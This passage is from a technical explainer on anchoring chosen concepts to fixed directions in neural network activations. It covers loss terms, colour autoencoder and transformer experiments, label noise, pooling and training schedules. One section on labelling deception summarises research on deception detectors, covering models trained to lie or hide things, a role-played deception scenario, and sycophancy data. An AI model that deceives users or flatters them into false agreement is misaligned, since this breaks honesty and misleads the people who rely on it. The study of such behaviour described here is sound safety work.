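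The anti-anchor term penalises any activation within 90 degrees of v. The anti-subspace term penalises any use of the coordinates in D. Both can apply to every example, so they need no labels.

*Experiment 2.9.1* uses both an anti-subspace term and an anti-anchor term to isolate red in a five-dimensional bottleneck. The anti-subspace term pushes all colours off the first axis, and the anti-anchor term, placed at (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0), pushes them away from the point opposite red. The terms behave differently near zero. If an activation's first coordinate is −0.1, its anti-subspace loss is only 0.01, and the gradient shrinks as the coordinate approaches zero. Its anti-anchor loss is 0.1, and the gradient stays strong until the coordinate reaches zero. The anti-anchor term can therefore remove small negative values, on cyan's side of the axis, that the squared term would leave.

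In a transformer, even placing the concept properly seems to require repulsion. Fraser deliberately left repulsion out of the first anchored transformer, and reports on Manifund that the anchor pulled the whole colour space along with red. An anti-subspace term stopped the other colours from being pulled along.

### One activation worked by hand

These are the losses for z = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), which lies 53 degrees from the first axis.

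| Term | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor at (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 − 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Subspace {1, 2} | 0² + 0² | 0 |
| Anti-subspace {1} | 0.6² | 0.36 |
| Anti-anchor at (−1, 0, 0, 0) | max(0, −0.6) | 0 |

To find which way the anchor term moves z, take the anchor direction and remove the part that lies along z, since rescaling cancels it:

$$(1, 0, 0, 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) = (0.64, -0.48, 0, 0)$$

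The first coordinate grows and the second shrinks. The anti-subspace term pushes in the opposite direction, 1.2 times as hard, so if this example is labelled red and both terms have the same weight, it will move away from the anchor.

A labelled example stops moving where the attraction from the anchor term balances the repulsion from the anti-subspace term. If these terms have weights λₐ and λᵣ, the example's cosine with the anchor settles at λₐ/(2λᵣ), or at 1 if that fraction is larger than 1. With equal weights, the example stops 60 degrees from the anchor. It can reach the anchor only if λᵣ is at most half of λₐ. This calculation leaves out the task loss, which also affects where the example ends up.

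How the code averages each loss term can matter as much as the term's weight. The training loop in *Experiment 1.8*, an early notebook, divides a term by the number of examples it applies to. If a batch of 64 contains only one example labelled red, the anchor term acts on that example at full weight, while the anti-subspace term, averaged over the whole batch, acts on it at only 1/64 of its weight. Averaging both terms over the batch would make the anchor term's effect on that example 64 times weaker. Copying loss weights between implementations that average differently could therefore give a very different result.

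### When the terms conflict

Fraser ran into a worse conflict in an early colour network, which used the soft unit-length penalty. The activations all started near the origin, and the easiest way to give them length 1 was to move them all to the same patch of the sphere. To spread them out, Fraser added a repulsion term that grew with the inverse square of the straight-line distance between two activations.

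The straight line between two points on a sphere passes through the interior, so pushing the points apart along that line also pushes them off the surface. The unit-length penalty then pulls them back. For two points 60 degrees apart, the outward component is half the size of the force. In phases of training with only six colours, the combined loss reached nearly 10,000, compared with about 1 at the start without repulsion.

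Fraser then based the repulsion on angle instead of distance, using the cosine to the power 10. This moves activations along the surface of the sphere without changing their length. Training became more stable, and the repulsion could stay on throughout. Fraser concluded that each term should control a different aspect of the geometry. The unit-length penalty controls the length of activations, angular repulsion controls how they are spread over the sphere, and the subspace term controls which dimensions they occupy.

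The rule is sensible, but the episode is weak evidence for it because Fraser's fix changed two things at once. The fix also replaced an inverse-square penalty, which has no upper limit, with a power of a cosine, which can't exceed 1. Under the old penalty, two activations 0.01 apart would add 10,000 to the total by themselves. Some of the improvement may have come from the limit instead of the change of direction.

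Explicit rescaling removes this conflict. The squared distance between two points on the sphere is 2 − 2cos θ, so distance and angle determine each other, and rescaling cancels any outward push. This also settles a doubt that *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* raises about its own anchor term, which used straight-line distance. For the activation in the example above, the squared distance to the anchor is 0.8, exactly twice the anchor loss.

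Other conflicts between loss terms are part of the method. The anti-subspace term opposes the anchor term along the same axis, but both are needed to reserve that axis for red. The separation term pushes labelled reds apart while the anchor term pulls them to a single point. Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed weights that worked for any of their experiments, so they had to vary them during training.

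Anchoring several concepts creates more conflicts. Suppose a developer puts two concepts on separate axes and some examples carry both labels. With equal weights, the best place for such an example is halfway between the anchors, at (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), where the two anchor losses add up to 0.59. Training can't reduce this further, because no activation can be at both anchors. Placing the anchors for related concepts closer together would reduce the loss, but then an intervention on one concept would affect the other more. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* lists this as an open problem and proposes measuring how many anchors a model can take before its performance suffers, using pairs of concepts that vary in how similar they are to begin with.

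Loss terms can conflict even when they seem to have separate purposes. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to two versions of the same item, such as two crops of one photograph, and dissimilar activations to different items. Lee, Lim and colleagues show in *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* that the two versions can't match perfectly once the loss pushes the average similarity between different items below a threshold. With four items, the threshold is a cosine of −1/3, because perfectly matched versions leave only four directions, and the average cosine between four directions can't be lower than that.

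### Other target shapes

Older methods aim for different shapes, and they differ in how much they leave to chance.

| Target shape | What the loss leaves undecided | Labels | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor or subspace | Everything outside the chosen place | A few, for chosen concepts | Controlling a few rare concepts |
| Supervised contrastive clusters | Where each cluster goes | Every example, or several of each class per batch | Classification, search and face recognition |
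| Concept whitening | The axes not assigned to a concept | A set of examples for each concept | Inspecting common concepts in image models |
| Orthogonality between concepts | Where the set of concepts goes as a whole | Every concept it separates | Concept bottleneck models with unrelated concepts |
| Decorrelated coordinates | What each coordinate represents | None | Reducing redundancy |
| Sparsity | Which feature lands on which coordinate | None | Exploring concepts nobody has listed |

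Supervised contrastive learning pulls together examples with the same label and pushes apart the rest. The standard loss for example i is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p / \tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a / \tau)}$$

where P(i) contains the other examples in the batch with the same label, and the constant τ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest examples. Like the separation term, this loss depends only on angles, so it doesn't control where a cluster ends up. The developer would have to search for red after training.

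The formula also needs at least two examples with the same label in a batch. There were about 83 labelled reds in the colour autoencoder's roughly 1,500 training batches, so only two or three pairs would have shared a batch in the entire run. With an anchor, a single labelled example is enough because it is compared with the anchor instead of another example.

Some methods come closer to SCA by controlling the clusters more directly. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) uses one objective to make each class compact and another to spread the classes over the sphere. A developer can adjust the two separately, which the ordinary classification loss doesn't allow. *Beyond Prototypes* (Ge, 2024) pulls activations towards class anchors that don't depend on the learned activations, so errors in those activations don't shift the anchors. This also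 helps when some classes have far fewer examples than others. But the method gives every class an anchor, whereas SCA leaves most concepts unanchored.

Image classifiers that group their classes into tighter, more clearly separated clusters tend to do better on the original task, but their features are less useful for new tasks. Clustering is harder in language, because two contexts that lead to the same next word may have little else in common. These are both reasons to shape only a few concepts in a general-purpose model.

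Concept whitening dates from 2020 and replaces batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each coordinate using averages over the batch. It has two steps:

1. Subtract the average activation μ and multiply by a matrix W, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1.
2. Rotate the result with a matrix Q, chosen so that examples of each concept have high values on that concept's own axis.

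The output is QᵀW(h − μ). Fraser and Wielopolski note that the method doesn't hurt performance but needs more supervision than SCA. It is also poorly suited to rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in one input in a thousand, and its axis is near zero for all the others. To reach a variance of 1, the axis would need values of around 32 whenever the concept appeared. More probably, unrelated information would fill the axis, and deleting the axis would then damage that information too. SCA's repelling terms instead keep the axis nearly empty.

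An orthogonality penalty pushes the directions of different concepts towards right angles, usually by summing the squared cosines between them. The concept orthogonal loss, a 2023 addition to concept bottleneck models, similarly separates different concepts but also draws examples of the same concept together. A decorrelation penalty instead sums the squared covariances between coordinates across a batch.

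SCA's separation term would become an orthogonality penalty if its exponent were 2. A pair of colours 45 degrees apart would then add 0.5 to the sum, whereas with an exponent of 100 it adds practically nothing. The penalty also couldn't reach zero for more than four activations, because only four directions can be at right angles to one another in four dimensions. For 64 activations, the average squared cosine between pairs can't fall below about 0.24. Even between a few concepts, right angles are not always desirable. Orange resembles red, so a developer who suppresses red may want orange to weaken too, but the intervention wouldn't affect orange if it were at right angles to red.

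A sparsity penalty usually adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, which favours activations with only a few non-zero entries. Among vectors of length 1, it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) a loss of 2, (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) a loss of 1.4 and (1, 0, 0, 0) a loss of 1. Unlike a contrastive loss, it pushes features onto the axes, but it doesn't determine which feature takes which axis. It would also distort the colour wheel by drawing hues towards the nearest axis.

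*Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* points out that the standard sparsity penalty SAEs use to discover features treats them as independent, although refusing a harmful request seems to depend on a pattern spread over many of them. The paper's method encourages neurons that are active together to have similar roles in the learned features. Steering with it made models refuse more harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones low. A single anchor could have the same problem as the standard penalty if the behaviour it is meant to capture has several loosely related parts.

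### Concepts that are not directions

*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* argues that SCA can work even though not all concepts are linear. The evidence supports this for concepts that fit in a known, flat subspace. In one experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski used the subspace term without an anchor to confine vibrant colours to two dimensions. Removing those dimensions damaged every strong colour they tested, from red to purple, but left black, grey and white almost unchanged. The circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found in language models has a similar shape, so the same term could in principle confine it too.

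But a developer usually won't know a concept's shape beforehand, so Fraser proposes reserving spare dimensions. If a concept needs two dimensions and the developer reserves five, the subspace loss is zero for any arrangement within those five, whether a circle, a spiral or several clusters. After training, a researcher would have to search only those five dimensions for the concept instead of thousands. Fraser hasn't tested this, and the colour wheel used only the two dimensions a circle requires.

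Other concepts can move into the spare dimensions unless repelling terms keep them out, and deleting the subspace would damage any that had. Repelling terms prevent this but leave the spare dimensions unused. Three unused dimensions would be nearly 5 per cent of the 64 in Fraser's transformer, but less than 0.1 per cent in a model with 4,096. A larger subspace also makes the concept's location less precise. Suppressing the concept means either removing all five dimensions or finding the right directions within them, which is a smaller version of the search that anchoring was meant to avoid.

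A subspace can't accommodate every kind of representation. The onion-like layers that researchers found in an older type of network encode a token's position in the length of a vector, and SCA's rescaling discards length. A network trained with SCA would have to represent position another way at the rescaled layer, which might make it worse at its main task.

A concept may also have several separate representations, as with colour names and codes in Fraser's transformer. A reserved subspace might have room for both. But the attracting term acts only on labelled examples, so those examples would have to include both names and codes, and a developer might not realise that the model represents them separately.

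## Choosing which examples, tokens and layers the loss acts on

An anchor term changes only the activations it applies to, so a developer has to decide which examples to label and, in a transformer, which tokens and layers the term acts on.

### Random labels for red

A short program could have labelled every red correctly in the colour autoencoder. Fraser and Wielopolski made the labels rare and unreliable on purpose, to imitate automated ratings of web text or annotators who disagree. A colour with components r, g and b gets the label "red" with probability

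$$p_{\text{red}} = 0.08 \left[ r \left( 1 - \frac{g}{2} - \frac{b}{2} \right) \right]^8$$

Each time a colour comes up in training, the code applies the label with this probability, so the same colour can have the label in one batch and lack it in the next.

The expression in brackets equals 1 for pure red, so pure red gets the label 8 per cent of the time. The eighth power makes the probability fall steeply for other colours. Each of the 512 training colours comes up about 188 times in a run, and the last column below is calculated from that figure.

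| Colour | (r, g, b) | Chance of a label | Expected labels per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure red | (1, 0, 0) | 8% | 15 |
| Red with a little green | (1, 0.14, 0) | 4.4% | 8 |
| Slightly darker red | (0.86, 0, 0) | 2.3% | 4 |
| Orange | (1, 0.57, 0) | 0.5% | 1 |
| Yellow | (1, 1, 0) | 0.03% | 0.06 |
| Blue, cyan, white or black | | 0 | 0 |

Over a run of 96,064 samples, the red label was applied 83 times on average, give or take 8, or to about 0.09 per cent of samples. The same colour can be labelled more than once, because training draws repeatedly from the same 512 colours. According to the formula, pure red should receive about one in six of these labels, and only 22 colours should receive one or more on average.

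This makes it hard to convert the figure into a labelling budget for text. A language model may see most of its training text only once, so 83 labels would mean 83 different passages, whereas 0.09 per cent of a trillion tokens is 900 million. The colour experiments don't show whether the number of labels or their share of the data matters.

For "vibrant", the probability is 0.01 times the tenth power of saturation multiplied by brightness. A fully saturated, bright colour gets the label 1 per cent of the time. There are 42 such colours on the grid, so the labels spread around the whole colour wheel. A run had about 108 "vibrant" labels.

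### What kind of noise the labels contain

Pure red is unlabelled 92 per cent of the time. A missing label does little harm when the loss has only an anchor term, because the example is just not pulled towards the anchor. It does more harm once there is an anti-subspace term, which applies to every example and so pushes unlabelled reds off the axis reserved for red.

The formula's false labels nearly all fall on colours close to red. It can label an orange as red, but never a blue. These mistakes may help, since redder colours get more pull. For text, Fraser and Wielopolski suggest weakly regularising every token, which relies on SCA being robust to label noise. Their experiments support this robustness for missed labels and near misses, but they didn't test false labels on examples unrelated to the concept.

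Real classifiers produce many false labels. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Data filtering needs that high catch rate because the model can learn from anything the filter misses. An anchor may not need it, so a developer could set the same kind of classifier to flag only the clearest cases, accepting many missed labels in exchange for fewer false ones. Nobody has tried this with SCA on text.

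Some evidence from language models suggests that missed labels are tolerable. When Shilov and colleagues left part of their Spanish text unlabelled, that part still mainly updated the weights reserved for Spanish. Their method masks gradients, though, and an added loss may behave differently. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that probes can work with very few examples of a concept. This may not carry over to anchors, because an anchor has to change where the model represents the concept, while a probe only has to find a direction that already exists.

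### Anchoring red in a transformer

In 2026 Fraser moved the anchor into a small transformer that learns equations such as "red + blue = purple". Each colour is one token, and the model must predict the answer, including for pairs it has never seen. Fraser chose the design after a series of experiments without the anchor, described on Manifund. A model with four layers and a vocabulary of 216 colours (six levels per component) answered unseen equations almost perfectly. In a related test, a grid of 27 colours was too coarse to express the mixtures.

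Every colour in the unanchored model was nearly perpendicular to every axis, as expected with 64-dimensional activations. Any strong alignment with the first axis after anchoring therefore comes from the added loss.

Each label applies to a whole equation, because a realistic label for text would cover a post or a paragraph. It means that the equation contains something red, without specifying which token. Pure red still triggers the label only 8 per cent of the time, and about 0.12 per cent of training lines are labelled. Pure red accounts for 31 per cent of the labelled lines, and the ten reddest colours for 85 per cent. The autoencoder's formula gives the same shares on a six-level grid, where red has fewer close neighbours than on the autoencoder's grid.

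Fraser fixed the method and hypotheses of each anchored experiment before running it. Several hypotheses failed, and those failures influenced the design of the next experiment.

In the first experiment, 2.1.6, the label depended on the first colour in the equation, and the anchor term pulled equally on every position. The anchor pulled the other colours along with red, although a probe could read red from the residual stream where Fraser expected it. This drift is unsurprising given the labels, because in a labelled line that begins "red + green", the loss pulls green, the plus sign and the equals sign as hard as it pulls red. Over many labelled lines, most other colours will appear next to red, so the loss pulls them towards red's anchor as well.

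Experiment 2.1.7 tested two remedies, separately and together. One was the anti-subspace term, and the other limited the anchor term to the first colour in the equation. Both helped, but limiting the anchor term helped more, and combining the two brought some further improvement. However, limiting the anchor term requires knowing which token contains the concept, and a developer working with ordinary text usually won't know that.

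Experiment 2.1.8 therefore went back to the anti-subspace term and varied its strength and timing. Keeping it strong for longer stopped the other colours from drifting while leaving red clearly separated from them. It was less clear whether reddish colours were still in a sensible order between red and the rest.

Uniform pull also meant that when the first colour in an equation was red, the activations at all the other positions pointed towards the anchor too, including those for the plus and equals signs. The model could still mix colours accurately, but an activation at the anchor no longer meant that the token at that position was red, only that there was red somewhere in the equation.

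### Concentrating the pull on the right token

Fraser's solution was to combine the anchor losses from all the positions in an equation with a soft minimum, so that positions already near the anchor get most of the pull. The function is called mellowmax and comes from *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In its soft-minimum form, the loss for an equation with n positions is

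$$\Omega_{\text{line}} = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\beta\, \Omega_i} \right)$$

where Ωᵢ is the anchor loss at position i, and β controls how sharply the function concentrates on the smallest losses. As β approaches 0, the result becomes a plain average. As β grows, it approaches the minimum. The share of the pull that position i receives is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\beta\, \Omega_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta\, \Omega_j}}$$

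To illustrate what β does, suppose the anchor losses in "red + blue = purple" are 0.4 for red, 1.0 for the plus sign, 1.1 for blue, 1.0 for the equals sign and 0.8 for purple.

| β | Loss for the line | red | + | blue | = | purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (plain average) | 0.86 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 31% | 17% | 15% | 17% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 79% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 11% |
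| 20 | 0.48 | almost 100% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

When β is 5, red gets about four fifths of the pull, even though the label doesn't identify it. Its share grows as red moves closer to the anchor.

In experiment 2.1.9, the label still depended on the first colour, but the loss had no information about position. At the embedding, where tokens enter the model, the loss still pulled mostly on the first colour. The other colours ended up about as far from the anchor's direction as in an unanchored model, and reddish colours were in a better order. Only the softest pooling Fraser tried (the lowest β) kept that order in every run.

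Experiment 2.1.10 removed the remaining regularity by letting either colour trigger the label. On each line, the pull went to whichever colour was red. Red was as well separated from the other colours as in a version where Fraser specified the position for the loss. Of the results, this is the most encouraging for text, where a concept can appear anywhere in a passage.

The experiments don't show why the pull settled on red and not on the plus sign, which appears in every labelled equation. The most likely reason is how often each token appears without a label. At least 8 per cent of equations containing pure red are labelled, compared with about 0.12 per cent of those containing a plus sign. The anti-subspace term pushes on both tokens in all their equations, so it can easily outweigh the rare pull on the plus sign. If this is right, pooling depends on the concept having its own tokens that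 are rare outside labelled text, and a passage labelled "deceptive" may not contain any.

In Fraser's main comparison, the accuracy (the fraction of answers exactly right) of every anchored version stayed within 0.02 of the unanchored model's. Linear probes recovered the whole colour cube about as well as they did without anchoring, although that measurement was noisy. A later survey of the settings confirmed that the main experiments were well below the point where anchoring starts to harm accuracy.

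### From equations to long passages

Fraser's equations have about five tokens, while a paragraph may have 500. The formula already corrects for length in one respect, by averaging the exponentials instead of adding them. *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator* (Lowe, Trappenberg and Oore, 2021) recommends the same correction when a network combines many values into one. If all 500 tokens had an anchor loss of 1 and β were 5, averaging would correctly give 1, while adding would give −0.24, even though an anchor loss can't be negative.

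Even with the correction, the pull spreads over more tokens as passages get longer. If one token has a loss of 0.4 and all the others have a loss of 1, then with β at 5 that token gets 83 per cent of the pull in a five-token equation but only 4 per cent in a 500-token passage. β would have to rise to almost 13 to give it 80 per cent in the longer passage. But Fraser got the most dependable ordering of colours with the softest pooling, so the sharper pooling that long passages need may harm the ordering. Shorter labelled passages would need less sharp pooling.

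A developer can also narrow the choice of tokens using the structure of the text. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B and chose the tokens for each by hand:

- For deception, they used only the model's reply, since the system prompt contained the word "deceptive" or "honest". This left 7 of the 56 tokens in one example.
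- For sycophancy, they also used only the reply, because that is where the model agrees or disagrees with the user.
- For high-stakes situations, they used all the words, because any part of a conversation can show that a lot is at risk.

They also removed the fixed formatting tokens from the high-stakes data. These made up 53 per cent of the tokens in a training example, were the same in every example, and diluted the signal. Such tokens would be a worse problem for an anchor with uniform pull, which would pull them towards the concept. Rules like these need no token-by-token labels. In Fraser's experiments, narrowing the pull helped more than adding repulsion.

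Probes for trained models combine tokens in several other ways. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares six, including the average, the maximum, the last token and a learned weighting. According to Bajwa and Poesio, the learned weighting, a softmax weighting and the plain average did best in that comparison, but in their own tests the best choice depended on the behaviour. An average can work well for a probe, but this doesn't justify using one for an anchor, because an anchor moves every token it includes. A probe leaves the activations unchanged, so irrelevant tokens only add noise.

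### Which layers to regularise

Fraser applied the anchor to the residual stream at every depth, using the same axis each time. This is simple and lets a later intervention use one direction everywhere, but it may be too strict for some layers. With pooling, most of the alignment was at the red token. Fraser is unsure whether that is the best place for it in the deeper layers, where the model may need information about red at the position where it computes the answer.

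The choice of layer also limits which concepts an anchor can capture. A loss trains only the layers before it, so a loss at the embedding can only change each token's vector, which is the same wherever the token appears. This is enough for "red", but an anchor for deception has to act after attention has brought in the context, because the same sentence can be honest in one conversation and a lie in another.

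Research on trained models offers no general rule for how deep the anchored layer should be. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reads activations at layer 31 of 80. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a layer four fifths of the way through each model in one of its lie-detection tests. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer depended on the behaviour and the data, and that the best layer for steering could be well before the best layer for detection. Training a probe at every layer and anchoring at the most accurate one could therefore put the anchor too late to control the behaviour.

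These results describe where models put concepts without guidance, but an anchor might shift a concept to a different depth. Anchoring the same concept at different layers and comparing the results would test this directly. Fraser's code repository, *SCA2* (z0u), lists such a comparison for the project's next stage, along with anchoring an operation such as addition instead of a colour. As of November 2026, Fraser had published no results from either.

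An operation will be a harder test than red of choosing both tokens and layers. Red has its own token, but an operation is something the model does with two colours, probably over several layers. If each operation has its own symbol, the soft minimum might select that symbol at the embedding. The loss would then position the symbol for addition as it does red, but leave the computation wherever the model happened to put it.

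### What labelling deception would require

Fraser's example of a realistic label is "this tweet contains a lie". A topic label, such as protein synthesis, is fairly close to a label for red, because a reader can usually tell whether it applies from the text alone. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believed, which may not be clear from the text.

Most lies in training text come from people or fictional characters, not from the model itself. Anchoring passages that contain these lies would give the model a known place to represent the idea of lying, but labels on other people's lies can't show whether the model would use the same place when it deceives a user.

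To label the model's own lies, a developer needs to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have examples they can label with confidence. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be deceiving Alice, or it may just have learned to respond to the name with a wrong answer. To tell which, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour depends on what the other person believes.

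Role-play causes a similar problem. In one standard test of honesty, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent hiding a security incident from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing its own posture and gaze. The test would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation.

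A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt changed its belief about its own identity, so its claim to be Qwen may have been an honest mistake. In the secret-agent scenarios, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity.

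Cooney and colleagues measured the noise in such labels, using a dataset in which a model counts as lying if it answers a question correctly in ordinary conditions but incorrectly when a correct answer might help someone cause harm. An automated checker disagreed with the official answer in 13 per cent of the samples labelled honest and 34 per cent of those labelled lying. The checker may have made mistakes too, but checks by hand suggested that about a third of the underlying questions had faulty answers. Unlike the noise in the colour labels, this noise is systematic. A faulty answer key can label a true statement as a lie every time the question comes up, so collecting more labels from the same source won't average the error out.

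For their own dataset, Cooney and colleagues first asked each model the questions under a neutral prompt and kept only those it answered correctly, as evidence that it knew the answer. They then used 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. This is a reasonable way to make better labels, but each set applies only to one model at one stage of its training. Fraser could write the labelling formula in advance because red is the same colour for every network. A language model has no beliefs to check at the start of training, so labels of this kind could only be made later, when the model may already represent deception in its own way.

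Labels from one kind of lying may not cover another either. Among the detectors Cooney and colleagues tested, three read activations or output probabilities. Their median accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to hide something, where guessing would score 0.5. If models represent the two kinds of lying this differently, an anchor trained on prompted lies could leave trained lies represented elsewhere.

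Fraser plans to start with sentiment, formality and refusal in a small language model, and names sycophancy as the leading candidate for a real safety target. Sycophancy is easier to label than deception because a developer can construct the cases. In the data Bajwa and Poesio used, a professor states a belief and asks for the model's view. The reply counts as sycophantic only if it agrees with something false. In 29 per cent of the non-sycophantic examples, the professor is right and the model agrees, so a probe that only detects agreement misclassifies them.

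An anchor term acts only on examples that have the label, so it would not use those honest agreements. All the sycophantic replies contain agreement, so the network could lower the loss by moving agreement in general to the anchor. To prevent that, a developer would have to label the honest agreements too and apply a repelling term to them.

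## Setting the weights and their schedule

Training follows the weighted sum of the loss terms' gradients. Fraser and Wielopolski use an optimiser called Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. Multiplying the whole loss by ten would therefore hardly change the training steps, so mainly the ratios between the weights matter. Multiplying only the anchor term by ten, for example, would change the direction of the steps.

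If the anchor's weight is too low, the other terms determine where red ends up, and the developer has to search for it. If the weight is too high, the activations of labelled examples lose the other information they encoded, or other concepts also move towards the anchor, as in Fraser's first anchored transformer. Too high a weight on repulsion keeps red off its own axis.

The right balance also changes during training because the losses shrink at different rates, so a weight that is modest early on can make a regularisation term larger than the task loss later. In *Experiment 2.4.1*, the simpler autoencoder, which has no repelling terms, was trained 60 times. At the end of training, the reconstruction error averaged less than 0.00005, but the anchor loss for red still averaged 0.0029. At a weight of 0.1, the highest in that experiment, the anchor term would add 0.00029 to the loss for a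 labelled red, more than five times the reconstruction error.

Changing the weights may not help if the network is too small to satisfy all the terms at once. In experiment 2.8, Fraser added an anti-anchor term so that deleting red would spare cyan. The term kept colours away from the point opposite red, but deleting red's axis then damaged many other colours too. Fraser suspected that the terms put too many constraints on the network.

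*Experiment 2.9* therefore added a fifth dimension to the bottleneck and a second hidden layer to both the encoder and the decoder. Deleting the axis now mainly damaged colours near red and left green, blue and purple almost unchanged. The separation and anti-anchor losses also fell further than before and stayed low. But Fraser had also added a term that kept greyish colours out of the first two dimensions, so the extra capacity may not explain all of the improvement. *Experiment 2.10* dropped that term and the anti-anchor term, and relied on an anti-subspace term whose weight changed during training.

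### The schedule for the colour autoencoder

Fraser and Wielopolski specify their schedules in the way animators specify movement. They list a few keyframes, each consisting of a training step and a value, and the code fills in the values between them. This is the schedule for the five-dimensional autoencoder, in which they reserved an axis for red:

| Training step | Learning rate | Anti-subspace weight | Anchor |
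|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 0 | 0.25 | Weak |
| 10 | 0.01 | Still high | Weak |
| About 200 | Between 0.01 and 0.1 | Falling | Becomes dominant |
| 750 | 0.1 | 0.003 | Dominant |
| 1,425 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The two anti-subspace weights above zero come from *Experiment 2.9.1*, which trained this network. According to *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, the schedule has ten pairs of one step and one weight across the anchor, anti-anchor and anti-subspace terms. The separation term and the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, have their own keyframes. The sources disagree about which repelling term is strongest at first. It is the anti-subspace term according to the paper, but the anti-anchor term according to a figure caption in *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*.

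The early repulsion clears the first axis while the network is still easy to reshape, but it then has to weaken so that red can move onto that axis. With an anchor weight of 0.1 and an anti-subspace weight of 0.25, both acting fully on a labelled red, the two terms would balance when red is 78 degrees from the anchor. Once the anti-subspace weight is 0.05 or less, the anchor can pull red all the way to it. Weaker repulsion also does less harm to the many unlabelled reds.

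The schedule also affects how many labels are useful. If the roughly 83 red labels are spread evenly over the run, about 11 arrive before step 200, while the anchor is still weak, and about 4 arrive after step 1,425, when its weight is zero. Fewer than 70 labels would then provide most of the anchoring.

The simpler autoencoder has no axis to clear, but the weights on its added terms also change during training. The subspace term stays strong for most of the run, which encourages the colour wheel to form in the first two dimensions. The anchor's weight peaks midway, rotating the wheel until red lines up with the first axis. The separation weight starts low and fades over the second half. In both networks, the weights on all added terms reach zero by step 1,425, so the last 75 steps optimise only the reconstruction.

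Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed weights that worked in any of their experiments. They suggest that changing the loss during training helps the optimiser get past conflicts between the terms. That is plausible, but they tuned the weights by hand and don't say how many fixed combinations they tried, so fixed weights that work may still exist.

### Starting with simple data

Before settling on this approach, Fraser also tried changing the data during training, which is called a curriculum. Training began with six colours (red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta), then added the other hues, and finally added darker and paler colours. The six colours were meant to form a colour wheel, and the rest to fill in the gaps. *Experiment 1.5* used a four-dimensional bottleneck, with two dimensions for hue and one each for brightness and saturation. After the first phase, an added term penalised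 movement of the six colours.

About 25 per cent of the curriculum runs produced what Fraser called a "crumpled" space, with the colours out of order. Runs with identical settings could succeed or fail depending on the network's random starting weights. Introducing new colours also badly distorted the space unless the learning rate or the weight on each new example was low.

Animations of the activations showed that the crumpling began while the network was training on only six colours. Fraser suspects that the 16-unit hidden layer used its spare capacity to learn a structure that suited those six colours but not the full set. The first phase also left out black and white, although they are also corners of the colour cube.

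*Experiment 1.7* instead trained on every colour from the start and used labels to choose which examples each loss term acted on. Fraser predicted that this would work better because the network would see the full range of data from the beginning. Different random starts consistently produced a smooth sphere with no crumpling, and there were no phases to manage.

This comparison changed both the order of the data and the way the loss terms selected examples, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the order. The six-colour phase is still the most likely cause, given when the crumpling happened. The result is a reason not to begin training a language model with a special phase of text about the anchored concepts. This doesn't rule out fine-tuning, because fine-tuning narrows a model's training from general text to particular behaviour, while Fraser's curriculum went from a narrow set to a broad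 one, which Fraser thinks is harder.

### Smooth and stepped changes

Fraser also expected gradual changes in the weights to make training more stable than sudden ones. To test this while still using the curriculum, Fraser wrote two schedules that were as similar as possible. The smooth one followed minimum-jerk curves, which come from robotics and avoid abrupt changes in acceleration. If a weight moves from w₀ to w₁, its value after a fraction τ of the transition is

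$$w(\tau) = w_0 + (w_1 - w_0)\,(10\tau^3 - 15\tau^4 + 6\tau^5)$$

The change in weight is only about 10 per cent complete a quarter of the way through, and half complete at the midpoint. The stepped schedule changed the weights all at once at the start of each phase, and used more phases for finer control. It also cut the learning rate almost to zero at each change, then raised it again.

In the stepped version, the loss jumped at each change, but this caused no apparent harm. The activations spread out suddenly at the start of each phase, yet both versions ended with almost the same arrangement and a similar loss. Partway through, the smooth version was the less regular of the two, with an uneven region near pink that had mostly disappeared by the end.

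The comparison found no clear advantage for smooth or stepped schedules. The stepped version lowered the learning rate at each change, so the comparison doesn't show that sudden changes are safe without that precaution. Fraser still prefers smooth schedules because they need fewer keyframes and are easier to adjust.

### What the transformer needed

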